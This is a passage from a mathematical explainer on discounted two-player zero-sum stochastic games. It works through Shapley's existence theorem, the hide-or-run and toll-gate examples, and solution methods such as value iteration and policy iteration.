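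Player 1 has to make a new draw at each stage. If he draws only once, with the same probabilities, and keeps that row, he still averages 1/5 at the first stage. But Player 2 has then seen his row, and she wins one unit at every later stage. The weights of those stages add up to 3, so his total is 1/5 − 3 = −14/5.

### Actions that change the next game

When players repeat M, they face the same matrix at every stage. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, let their actions influence which matrix they face next. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general model of a game that changes over time. A finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has four parts:

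- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions for each player in each state
- a reward r(s, a, b), which Player 2 pays Player 1 if they choose actions a and b in state s
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, b), which give the chance that the next state is s′ and add up to 1 over all s′

Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* sets out the order of events, which is the same in every stage. Both players know the current state. They choose their actions simultaneously, and each then sees what the other chose. Player 2 pays the reward, chance selects the next state, and both players see it. A game with a single state is a repeated matrix game. If only one player has choices, the game is a Markov decision process.

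In a game with states, an action that increases a player's reward now can reduce his later rewards. Suppose we add a second state to M, a toll gate, where neither player has a choice and Player 1 pays one unit. Play moves to the gate whenever both coins are heads, and returns to M one stage later. After any other result, play stays in M. Two heads still win Player 1 two units immediately, but he must then spend a stage at the gate and pay one unit before he can play for more.

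### The hide-or-run game

A better-known example needs only one state with choices in it. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits it to a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau, and calls it Hide-or-Run. In the story that goes with it, as *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) tells it, Player 1 is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by a snowball. Player 2 has exactly one snowball. At each stage he hides or runs, and she waits or throws:

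| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0, and they play again | 1, and play ends |
| Run | 1, and play ends | 0, and play ends |

If she throws while he hides, she wastes her snowball and he can walk home, so his payoff in that cell is 1. He also gets home if he runs while she waits. If he runs while she throws, she hits him. If he hides while she waits, nothing happens and they face the same choice again.

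Strictly speaking, the game has a second state, "over", in which the reward is 0 and which play never leaves. Sorin calls such a state absorbing.

*Beyond Optimality* (2026) describes this game from the thrower's side, with Ada holding the snowball and Bertrand behind a rock. Computer scientists usually study it without discounting, so that Player 1 cares only about whether he ever gets home. With a discount factor of 3/4, he also cares about how soon. Getting home at the first stage is worth 1 to him, at the second 3/4, and at the tenth only about 0.08. Each stage he spends hiding therefore reduces his reward for getting home, even when the thrower doesn't throw.

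### What a strategy can depend on

A history lists all past states and actions and the current state. In general, a strategy assigns each possible history a probability distribution over actions. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes two simpler kinds. A Markovian strategy depends only on the current state and the stage number, and a stationary strategy depends only on the current state.

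Each stage of repeated M can end in four ways, so a player may face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories in the first three stages. A pure strategy assigns an action to each history, and there are more than two million ways to do this for those 21. By contrast, a stationary strategy for Player 1 is a single number, the probability of Row 1.

Players can also randomize, either by picking a complete plan at random before the game starts or by making a separate random choice at each history. Sorin notes that, by a theorem of Harold Kuhn, the two are equivalent if players remember what they did and what they knew. For example, the player who draws one row of M and keeps it produces each sequence of rows with the same probability as a player who plays Row 1 with probability 2/5 at the first stage and then repeats his last move. So it is enough to consider strategies that randomize stage by stage.

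In the hide-or-run game, play continues only after "hide" and "wait", so only one history matters at each stage. A strategy for Player 1 therefore gives a probability of hiding at each stage, and it is stationary if these probabilities are all equal. For example, hiding twice and then running is a strategy that isn't stationary.

Farina points out that stationary strategies are usually not optimal when the players know how many stages they will play, because the best action depends on how many are left. At the last stage, for example, Player 2 has no reason to save her snowball. In a game without a last stage, players who return to a state face the same endless game as before.

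This depends on both players seeing the state. Sorin explains that if one of them doesn't, the players no longer share a starting point from which to assess the rest of the game. Seeing the opponent's past actions is less important, because a player can carry out a stationary strategy without remembering them.

### Adding up the rewards

Number the stages from 0, and let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the rewards. Player 1's discounted total is

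r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This infinite sum always settles on a definite number. A finite game has only finitely many rewards, so none of them is larger in size than some number R. The reward at stage t then contributes at most γᵗR, and everything from stage n onward contributes at most

γⁿR + γⁿ⁺¹R + … = γⁿR/(1 − γ)

which shrinks to zero as n grows. In repeated M, R is 2, so with γ = 3/4 no total can exceed 8 in size. After twenty stages, the rest of the game can change the total by no more than about 0.025.

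Without discounting, the sum of rewards may not exist. If Player 1 receives 1 at every stage, the total grows without bound. If his rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. One can use long-run averages instead, but they have their own difficulties.

The limit on the size of the rewards matters too. If the rewards doubled at every stage, their discounted sum would grow without limit under a discount factor of 3/4, since each discounted reward would be 1.5 times the one before. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, allow rewards without an upper limit as long as discounting outpaces their growth. For example, rewards that start at 1 and grow by 20% a stage have a discounted total of 10 with γ = 3/4, because each discounted reward is 0.9 times the last.

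The total also depends on chance, through the players' random choices and through the transitions. For a given pair of strategies, V(s) is the expected discounted total when play starts in state s. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, observes that one can take the expectation stage by stage, because the remainder of the sum shrinks at the same rate on every path the game might take:

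V(s) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

Suppose that Player 2 waits with probability 1/2 at every stage, and that Player 1 hides twice and then runs. At each stage they reach, he wins with probability 1/2. They reach the first stage for certain, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/4, so

V = 1/2 + (3/4)(1/4) + (9/16)(1/8) = 97/128

or about 0.76. Every pair of strategies has its own V, which generally differs from the value of the game.

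### One equation for each state

When both players use stationary strategies, there is no need to add up infinitely many terms. Let r(s) be the average reward in state s under these strategies, and let P(s, s′) be the probability that state s′ follows state s. Then

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The first term is what Player 1 expects at the current stage. At the next stage, play is in some state s′, and since the strategies ignore the past, the players behave exactly as they would if the game had started there. What follows is worth V(s′) at that point, and γV(s′) one stage earlier. With the numbers V(s) and r(s) written as columns and P as a matrix, the equations become

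V = r + γPV, or V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix.

In the hide-or-run game, suppose that both players choose each action with probability 1/2. Two of the four cells pay 1, so the average reward is 1/2, and they play again with probability 1/4. The "over" state is worth nothing. So

V = 1/2 + (3/4)(1/4)V, which gives V = 8/13

For any stationary pair in which Player 1 hides with probability h and Player 2 waits with probability w, the same steps give

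V = (h + w − 2hw)/(1 − γhw)

If she waits half the time, the formula with γ = 3/4 gives him 1/2 for always running and 4/5 for always hiding. If he hides half the time, she can cut his total to 1/2 by always throwing. When both choose each action half the time, his total is 8/13. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could do better by changing strategy alone. His equilibrium total is 2/3.

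The toll gate needs two equations. If the players toss fair coins whenever they are in M, Player 1 averages 1/4 there, and they move to the gate with probability 1/4:

V(M) = 1/4 + (3/4)[(3/4)V(M) + (1/4)V(gate)]

V(gate) = −1 + (3/4)V(M)

The solution is V(M) = 4/19 and V(gate) = −16/19. Without the toll, fair coins would give Player 1 a total of 1. With the toll, two heads are worth 2 − (3/4)(16/19) = 26/19 to him and two tails are worth 1 + (3/4)(4/19) = 22/19, so the toll reduces the advantage of two heads over two tails from 1 to 4/19.

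These equations always have exactly one solution. Suppose V and W both solve them, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. Subtracting one set of equations from the other shows that the difference in each state is γ times an average of the differences in the next states, so it is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D is zero. This argument fails when γ = 1. For example, if Player 1 always hides and Player 2 always waits, the equation is then V = V, which every number satisfies. With γ = 3/4 it is V = (3/4)V, which gives the correct value, V = 0.

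Neyman writes the inverse matrix as a sum:

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry of Pᵗ for states s and s′ is the probability of being in s′ exactly t stages after starting in s. Each entry of the inverse is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ from s, with a visit after t stages counted as γᵗ of a visit. Starting in M, the players make an expected 64/19 discounted visits to M and 12/19 to the toll gate, which add up to 4. Player 1 gains 1/4 on average per visit to M and loses 1 per visit to the gate, so his expected discounted total is again 16/19 − 12/19 = 4/19.

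### What the discount factor stands for

The simplest interpretation of the discount factor γ is that it measures a player's impatience. A player with γ = 3/4 is indifferent between three-quarters of a unit of reward now and one unit at the next stage.

Economists often derive the discount factor from an interest rate. In the notation used here, *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) gives the relation as γ = 1/(1 + i), where i is the interest rate per stage. At 5% interest, γ is about 0.952. A factor of 3/4 corresponds to a rate of 33⅓%, since a player who deposits 3/4 of a unit at that rate has one unit a stage later.

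In Shapley's own model, play may stop after every stage, with positive probability whatever the players do, and rewards are not discounted. If play continues with probability 3/4 each time, the players reach stage t with probability (3/4)ᵗ, so the expected sum of rewards equals the sum discounted by 3/4 per stage. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that the expected total is at most R/z if no reward is larger than R and the chance of stopping is always at least z.

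The two versions give the same total reward on average, but not in each play of the game. If Player 1 receives one unit at every stage, discounting with γ = 3/4 gives him exactly 4. With a stopping chance of 1/4 after each stage, he receives 4 on average, but a quarter of the time he gets only one unit, and about 6% of the time he gets more than ten. This variation makes no difference if the rewards are utilities.

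An "over" state lets us use a fixed γ even when Shapley's stopping probability varies with the state and the actions. Suppose play stops with probability 1/4 after some pairs of actions and 1/2 after others. We can set γ = 3/4 and send play to "over" with probability 1/3 after the riskier pairs. For those pairs, the chance of continuing times the discount factor is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, as required.

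Feng and Guo let the discount factor depend on the state. They have in mind a firm whose borrowing costs depend on how much cash it holds. The weight of a future reward is the product of the discount factors in the states visited before it arrives. If the factor is 0.9 in one state and 0.5 in another, a reward that arrives after one stage in each has weight 0.45. Because the players' actions influence which states are visited, they influence the weights of future rewards as well as the rewards themselves.

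### Totals and averages

Many authors multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ:

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The weights now add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the rewards and stays within their range. The equations for a stationary pair become V = (1 − γ)r + γPV. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* uses λ for 1 − γ, so λ is the weight on the present and 1 − λ the weight on the future. The 2019 tutorial also uses λ this way, as its discount factor, so a discount factor of 1/4 there corresponds to γ = 3/4 here.

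For a fixed γ, the two versions rank strategies the same way and have the same equilibria. A deviation that raises the average by 0.01 raises the total by 0.04 if γ is 3/4, and by 1 if γ is 0.99. The average is more convenient for repeated M, because its value is 1/5 for every γ, while the total value rises from 4/5 at γ = 3/4 to 20 at γ = 0.99. In the hide-or-run game, Player 1 can win only once, so the total is more informative. If both players toss fair coins and γ is 0.99, his total is about 0.66, but his average is less than 0.01.

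### When the players discount differently

If Player 2 pays Player 1 the reward at every stage, their payoffs sum to zero at every stage. Their totals also sum to zero if both use the same γ. With different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the sum of the two totals is

(γ₁ − γ₂)r₁ + (γ₁² − γ₂²)r₂ + …

which is zero for some sequences of rewards but not for others. Suppose that Player 1 receives 1 now and pays 1.5 at the next stage, and that his discount factor is 0.5 while hers is 0.9. His total is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. Hers is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35. Both gain, although each payment was a pure transfer.

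This is an ordinary loan. He is impatient enough to repay up to 2 units for each unit he borrows, and she is willing to lend if she gets back at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Any repayment between these amounts benefits both. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, make the general point for two-player repeated games. With a common discount factor, the players' average payoffs always lie within the range they could reach by mixing the payoffs of a single stage, but with different factors they can usually go beyond it, because the players can trade early payoffs for late ones.

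Whether two players share a discount factor depends partly on what it represents. If it is the chance that play continues, they share it. If it comes from an interest rate, they share it only if they can borrow and save on the same terms. If it measures impatience, they have no particular reason to share it. Kochov and Song (2022), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, consider players whose impatience may vary with how much they consume, so two people with identical tastes can discount differently if one is richer.

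Lehrer and Pauzner found that many profitable trades cannot be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are. In a repeated zero-sum matrix game, none can. If we subtract the value of the matrix from every reward, each player can guarantee an average of 0 at every stage, so neither player's expected future total can be negative in equilibrium. Let G be the sum of the two players' expected totals. The current payment cancels out of G, so G is at most 0.9 times what the players expect it to be at the next stage, where 0.9 is the larger discount factor. If G were positive, it would have to grow by at least 11% a stage forever, which is impossible when the rewards are bounded. So G is zero, which means that neither player gets more than they can guarantee alone and the borrower would never have a good enough reason to repay.

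States can solve the borrower's problem. Suppose that each player either signs a contract or refuses. If both sign, Player 2 pays 1 to Player 1, and play moves to a state where neither has a choice. There Player 1 pays back 1.5 and play ends. If either refuses, play ends immediately and nobody pays. With discount factors of 0.5 for Player 1 and 0.9 for Player 2, both signing is an equilibrium that gives them 0.25 and 0.35 respectively. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, with payoffs of zero, because neither player can bring about the loan alone. Two equilibria of a zero-sum game can't have different payoffs, so this game isn't zero-sum, even though every payment goes from one player to the other.

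## Why every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium

The borrower and lender had two equilibria with different payoffs because they discounted the future differently. With a shared discount factor, this can't happen in a zero-sum game. Shapley proved in 1953 that in every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game with γ below 1, each state s has a value V\*(s). He also proved that each player has a stationary strategy that secures this value from every starting state, even against an opponent who uses the whole history of play. So in the hide-or-run game, Player 1 can use the same probability of hiding in every round.

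### Why the matrix theorem is not enough

Player 1's pure plans in the hide-or-run game are to run at once, to hide any finite number of times and then run, or to hide forever. Player 2 has a similar list, so the table of all plans is infinite. Von Neumann's theorem covers only finite tables, and an infinite table may have no value, as in Wald's game, where the higher number wins.

Discounting prevents that failure. Two plans that agree for many stages give almost the same total, because later stages have little weight. The payoff is therefore continuous, and the set of plans is compact, so the game has a value by Glicksberg's theorem. But the optimal strategies may be mixtures of infinitely many complete plans, and the theorem doesn't show that one distribution over actions per state is enough.

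Allowing only stationary strategies from the start causes a different problem, because the payoff may not meet the conditions of the standard minimax theorem for infinite sets of strategies. As *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) states it, the theorem requires the payoff to be concave in Player 1's strategy and convex in Player 2's. Concavity means that a strategy halfway between two others earns at least the average of what they earn. Suppose that γ is 3/4 and Player 2 waits half the time. Always running then earns Player 1 a total of 1/2 and always hiding earns 4/5, for an average of 0.65. Hiding half the time is halfway between them but earns only 8/13, or about 0.615, so the payoff is not concave in Player 1's strategy.

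Player 1 could get the 0.65 by tossing one coin before the game and sticking to the result. This strategy isn't stationary, because he has to remember how the coin landed. Tossing a new coin at every stage changes how long play lasts, so the probability of hiding appears in both the numerator and the denominator of his total. Attia and Oliu-Barton write the payoff of any stationary pair as a ratio of two determinants.

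A theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958 replaces concavity with a weaker condition. For Player 1, it is enough that, for any given amount, the strategies earning at least that amount form a convex set. The hide-or-run game meets this condition, but a game with two states can fail it even if only one player has choices. Suppose Player 1 can take 3/8 and end the game, or move to a second state where a good action gives him 1 and a bad action gives him 0. Let γ = 3/4. He earns 3/8 with the strategy of taking the 3/8 at the start and choosing the bad action if he ever reaches the second state. He also earns 3/8 if he always moves on and chooses the good action half the time. The strategy halfway between these takes the 3/8 half the time and otherwise moves on and chooses the good action with probability 1/4. It earns only 9/32, so the strategies that earn at least 3/8 do not form a convex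 set.

### The Shapley operator

Shapley's proof deals with one stage at a time. Suppose the players already knew what each state would be worth at the next stage. The current stage would then be an ordinary matrix game. In state s, the entry for actions a and b would be the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next state:

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′)

The value of this matrix game is a new estimate of what state s is worth. The Shapley operator T computes this estimate for every state, turning one list of estimates V into another, TV.

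In the hide-or-run game, the state "over" is worth 0. If v is the estimate for the other state, the matrix is:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | γv | 1 |
| Run | 1 | 0 |

If γv is less than 1, this matrix has no pure saddle point, and its value, by the formula for two-by-two games, is 1/(2 − γv). T replaces v with this value.

The proof uses the fact that if no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the value changes by at most d. Let A be the old matrix and B the new one. If Player 1 uses his optimal strategy for A in the game B, each column average is at most d lower than it was in A, so the value of B is at least the value of A minus d. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives the opposite bound. The value often changes by much less than d. When the prize for two heads in M rose from 2 to 5, the value rose by only 3/10.

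Now take two lists of estimates, V and W, that differ by at most D in any state. The matrices built from them have the same rewards and transition probabilities. Corresponding entries differ by γ times an average of the differences between V and W, which is at most γD. The values of the matrices then also differ by at most γD:

max |TV − TW| ≤ γ max |V − W|

A contraction is a rule that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. In Shapley's original model, which Kalogiannis follows, this factor is instead the largest possible chance that play continues.

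Suppose we apply T repeatedly, starting from any list V₀. If the first application changes no estimate by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third none by more than γ²c, and so on. The changes after the nth application add up to at most γⁿc/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the estimates converge to a limit V\*, and applying T to V\* leaves it unchanged. No other list has this property, because T brings any two different lists closer together and so cannot leave both unchanged.

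This is Banach's fixed-point theorem. Repeating Nash's rule may not lead to an equilibrium, but repeating the Shapley operator always leads to V\*.

For each state, each player takes an optimal mixture of the matrix game built with V\* and uses it whenever play is in that state. Neither player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that depends on the history, because at every stage each player's mixture secures the total given by V\*. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, shows that no other stationary strategies are optimal from every starting state. A player who uses a mixture that isn't optimal for some state's matrix can be held to less than the value when play starts there.

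### Solving the hide-or-run game

In the hide-or-run game, the fixed point satisfies

v = 1/(2 − γv), or γv² − 2v + 1 = 0

and the solution is

v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ))

With γ = 3/4, the square root is 1/2 and the value is 2/3. The quadratic equation's second root, v = 2, is not a fixed point of T. At that root γv is 3/2, so the matrix has a pure saddle point at "hide" and "throw" with value 1, and T maps 2 to 1.

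When v is 2/3, hiding while Player 2 waits is worth 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the matrix becomes:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 1/2 | 1 |
| Run | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 hides with probability 2/3. His expected payoff is then (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1) = 2/3 if Player 2 waits and (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(0) = 2/3 if she throws. The matrix is symmetric, so Player 2 also waits with probability 2/3, which limits him to 2/3 whether he hides or runs.

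For γ = 1/2, the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. This is irrational even though the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are all rational, whereas a matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value.

The toll-gate game also has an irrational value. In that game, the players play M, but after two heads Player 1 has to spend a stage at the gate and pay one unit. Let u be the value of M and g the value of the gate. Then g = −1 + (3/4)u, and u is the value of this matrix:

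| | Column 1 (heads) | Column 2 (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (heads) | 2 + (3/4)g | −1 + (3/4)u |
| Row 2 (tails) | −1 + (3/4)u | 1 + (3/4)u |

Solving the two equations gives u ≈ 0.202 and g ≈ −0.849. Without the toll, the repeated game was worth 4/5 to Player 1. Both players now show heads with probability about 0.475, up from 2/5. Even though heads can lead to a toll, Player 1 shows heads more often because the toll makes two heads less bad for Player 2, and he needs the increase to keep her indifferent between her columns.

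### When one player controls the transitions

The linear programs that solve matrix games don't extend directly to stochastic games. For Player 1 to guarantee V(s) in state s, his probabilities xᵢ must satisfy one inequality for each column j:

Σᵢ xᵢ r(s, i, j) + γ Σᵢ xᵢ Σ p(s′ | s, i, j)V(s′) ≥ V(s)

The inequality multiplies the unknowns xᵢ and V(s′) together, so it isn't linear. But if the transitions depend only on Player 2's action, the xᵢ in the second term add up to 1 and disappear. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, Raghavan describes how he and Parthasarathy used this in 1981 to solve such games with a single linear program.

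Suppose, for example, that play moves to the toll gate whenever Player 2 shows heads, whatever Player 1 shows. With p as Player 1's probability of heads, the conditions are

3p − 1 + (3/4)g ≥ u

1 − 2p + (3/4)u ≥ u

g = −1 + (3/4)u

The largest possible u is −4/13, with p = 7/13. Player 2 still shows heads with probability 2/5, as in M. Each of her columns has the same continuation in both rows, so the future doesn't affect Player 1's choice between rows, and 2/5 still makes him indifferent. All these numbers are rational because a linear program with rational data has a rational solution when that solution is unique.

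Vrieze studies a program that Rothblum proposed in 1979 for the general case, in which the products remain. Its variables are Player 2's strategies and the states' values, and it minimizes the sum of those values. Nonlinear programs often have points that small changes can't improve but larger changes can. Vrieze proves that this one has none, so every local minimum gives the value of the game and an optimal strategy for Player 2. The multipliers on the constraints give an optimal strategy for Player 1, just as they give the opponent's mixture in a matrix game. This proves Shapley's theorem a second way, without using the contraction.

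### Value iteration

The contraction proof is also a method of calculation, known as value iteration. Starting from v = 0 with γ = 3/4, the first four estimates for the hide-or-run game are:

| Applications of T | Estimate | Distance from 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.006 |

An initial estimate of 0 means that nothing after the current stage counts, so the nth estimate is the value of a game that ends after n stages. In this game, the value also equals Player 1's optimal probability of hiding. He hides half the time with one stage left, about 62% of the time with two, and 65% of the time with three. These probabilities approach the stationary probability of 2/3 as the number of remaining stages grows.

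The contraction gives an error bound before any calculation beyond the first step:

distance from V\* after n steps ≤ γⁿc/(1 − γ)

where c is the largest change in the first step. Here c is 1/2, so the bound after four steps is 0.63, more than a hundred times the actual error. Vrieze gives a sharper test that uses the latest step. Let m be the smallest change in any state during that step and M′ the largest. Then the true value of each state is at least its current estimate plus γm/(1 − γ), and at most its estimate plus γM′/(1 − γ). In the fourth step, the estimate for the hide-or-run state rose by 0.011 and the estimate for "over" didn't change. The value must therefore be between 0.661 and 0.695.

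The error shrinks to about a third of its size at each step, whereas the contraction bound guarantees only a reduction to three-quarters. An error in the estimate matters only if play continues, which requires Player 1 to hide and Player 2 to wait. In equilibrium this happens with probability 4/9, so each step multiplies the error by about 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3. In games that never end, the error may shrink by a factor of only γ per step, which makes value iteration slow when γ is near 1.

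A player doesn't need the exact value to play well. If Player 1 stops calculating after the fourth step and hides with probability 0.661 at every stage, he guarantees a total of about 0.661. Vrieze's bounds show that for any finite game, enough steps produce strategies as close to optimal as one likes.

### Policy iteration

Value iteration finds strategies at each step but keeps only the values. In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (Hoffman and Karp, 1966), the strategies have a larger role. The article deals with play that never ends, but Vrieze gives a version of its method for discounted games. Each round has three steps:

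1. Build the matrix game for each state from the current estimates, and find an optimal mixture for Player 2 in each.
2. Suppose that she uses these mixtures forever, and find Player 1's best response to them. He is now the only player with choices left, so this is a Markov decision process.
3. Take what his best response earns from each state as the new estimates.

In the hide-or-run game, if the initial estimate is 0, Player 2 waits half the time. Player 1's best response is always to hide, which earns him 4/5. With 4/5 as the new estimate, she waits with probability 5/7. His best response is then always to run, which earns him 5/7, or about 0.714. The next two estimates are 0.683 and 0.672.

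These estimates approach 2/3 from above, because each is the most Player 1 can earn against a particular strategy of Player 2. Player 2 can therefore stop at any round and know the most she might have to pay. But the method isn't faster than value iteration in this game, because its error also shrinks to about a third of its previous size each round, and each round takes more work.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak published a faster method in 1969. Their method takes both players' mixtures from the matrix games, assumes both players keep them forever, and calculates the resulting totals from the linear equations V = r + γPV. In the hide-or-run game, the first three estimates are 0.615, 0.66606 and 0.6666665. Raghavan notes that this is Newton's method when the operator is smooth enough. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent line, finds the solution for that line, and repeats from there.

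Raghavan also reports tests that Michèle Breton ran for her doctoral thesis, using random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state. The method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak was the fastest whenever it converged. Hoffman and Karp's method was better than Shapley's at approximating values, while Shapley's was better at finding nearly optimal strategies.

The faster method doesn't always converge, however. Here is a game in which it fails, with γ = 3/4:

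| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, and they play again | −3, and play ends |
| Row 2 | −2, and they play again | −2, and they play again |

The value is −3. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses Row 1 and Player 2 ends the game with Column 2. If Player 1 switched to Row 2 forever, he would get −8, and if Player 2 switched to Column 1 forever, she would lose 8.

Suppose the method starts from an estimate of 0. Player 1 could lose 3 with Row 1 but would lose only 2 with Row 2, so he chooses Row 2. If he does this forever, his total is −2 × 4 = −8, which becomes the new estimate. Playing again now adds (3/4)(−8) = −6, so Row 1 is worth −4 against Column 1 and −3 against Column 2, and Row 2 is worth −8. He chooses Row 1, and Player 2 chooses Column 1. If they do this forever, his total is 2 × 4 = 8, which becomes the new estimate. Playing again now adds 6, so Row 2 is worth 4, while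 he could still lose 3 with Row 1. He goes back to Row 2, the estimate returns to −8, and the cycle repeats forever.

The method fails because it evaluates each pair of strategies as if the players would keep them forever, but the players change strategies as soon as they see the new estimates. In terms of Newton's method, the graph of the operator is steep at −8 and at 8 but flat around −3, so the tangent at either end overshoots the solution. Value iteration moves from 0 to −2 and then to −3, where it stays. Hoffman and Karp's method can reach −3 from 0 in one round, because Player 2 can choose Column 2, against which Player 1 can get at most −3.

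In 1973 Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair claimed to have proved that the faster method always converges. Vrieze reports that their proof was wrong and that Van der Wal refuted the claim with a counterexample in 1977. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak had proved convergence only under certain conditions, such as γ being below 1/3. Another condition allows larger discount factors if the players' actions have little influence on the next state.

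Van der Wal also found a family of methods that always converge. Each round keeps Player 2's mixtures fixed, as in Hoffman and Karp's method, but Player 1 improves his response for only a chosen number of stages. With one stage the method is value iteration, and with no limit it is Hoffman and Karp's method.

### A formula with a single matrix

Shapley's equations link all the states, so finding the value of one state requires finding the others too. Attia and Oliu-Barton found a way to treat each starting state separately. They use a matrix with one row for each of Player 1's pure stationary strategies and one column for each of Player 2's. For each row and column, the total payoff from the chosen starting state is a ratio n/d, where d is always positive. For any number z, putting n − zd in each cell gives a matrix W(z). The value of the stochastic game from that state is the only z for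 which the matrix game W(z) has value zero.

For the hide-or-run game, n is h + w − 2hw and d is 1 − γhw, where h and w are the probabilities of hiding and waiting. With γ = 3/4, W(z) is:

| | Always wait | Always throw |
|---|---|---|
| Always hide | −z/4 | 1 − z |
| Always run | 1 − z | −z |

If this matrix has no pure saddle point, its value is zero when z²/4 = (1 − z)². This equation has two solutions, z = 2/3 and z = 2. At z = 2 the matrix has a pure saddle point and its value is −1, so the solution is z = 2/3, as before.

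The number z is a proposed value for the game. Player 1 earns at least z when n/d ≥ z, or equivalently when n − zd ≥ 0. The ratio n/d isn't concave in his strategy, which is why the minimax theorem couldn't be applied directly. But n and d are each linear in his probabilities for any one state, so n − zd is too. The matrix W(z) therefore represents mixed stationary strategies correctly, even though its rows and columns list only pure ones. Raising z lowers every entry, so the value of W(z) is zero for only one z.

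This also gives a simple way to search for z. The value of the matrix is about 0.115 at z = 1/2, which is too low, and about −0.054 at z = 3/4, which is too high, so the correct z lies between them. Each test of the midpoint halves the interval.

The drawback is the size of the matrix. If Player 1 has two actions in each of 20 states, he has 2²⁰ pure stationary strategies, so W(z) has more than a million rows. By contrast, if Player 2 also has two actions in each state, one step of value iteration requires solving only 20 two-by-two matrix games. The formula is most useful for games with few states and for proofs that study one state's value at a time.

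### More players and overlapping interests

In 1964 Fink and Takahashi independently extended Shapley's existence result to games with any finite number of players and any rewards. They showed that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* calls this a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is another common name for it.

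Farina proves the theorem by applying Nash's rule in every state at once. For each action in a state, the rule computes how much a player would gain by taking that action once and then returning to the current strategy, and it gives more probability to actions that bring a gain. The players' totals under stationary strategies vary continuously with the action probabilities, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point, where no player can gain from a one-time change. When the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process. In such a process, if no one-time change helps in any state, no other strategy helps either, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium.

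Shapley's proof doesn't extend to these games because his operator requires each matrix game to have a single value. When interests overlap, a matrix game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as the drivers' game does. An operator would have to select one of them, and a small change in the estimates could eliminate that equilibrium and make the operator's output jump. The operator would then not be a contraction, and repeated calculation would not be guaranteed to converge.

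A discounted game that is not zero-sum may also have no stationary equilibrium in pure strategies, even with perfect information, meaning that only one player has a choice in each state. Shapley observed that in zero-sum games with perfect information, both players have optimal stationary strategies that are pure. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, cite a counterexample by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman for games that are not zero-sum. It has two players, who each control one state with two actions, and its only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

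Hansen and Nie also showed that a two-player game with perfect information and rational data has at least one rational stationary equilibrium. Finding one is complete for the class PPAD, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game with arbitrary payoffs. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for such problems, although a solution always exists. Hansen and Nie also constructed three-player games with perfect information whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. For zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, they described the exact difficulty of computing optimal stationary strategies as an open question.

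### Stopping and changing discount factors

Shapley's contraction argument has proved easier to extend when the game remains zero-sum. Feng and Guo apply it to games in which either player can end play at any stage and the discount factor depends on the state. If Player 1 stops in state s, he receives a payment g₁(s). If Player 2 stops first, he receives g₂(s). The estimate for each state becomes

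max{min{value of continuing, g₂(s)}, g₁(s)}

Player 2 won't let the game continue if she would lose more than g₂(s) by doing so, and Player 1 won't continue for less than g₁(s). Cutting off two numbers at the same limits can't move them further apart, so the new operator is still a contraction if all the discount factors stay below some number less than 1. It therefore has a single fixed point, which is the value of the game.

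Suppose Player 1, but not Player 2, may quit the original toll-gate game at any stage for a payment of 0. At the gate, paying the toll and continuing is now worth about −0.61 to Player 1, so he quits there, but in M he prefers to continue. The right to quit raises the value of M from about 0.20 to 0.53.

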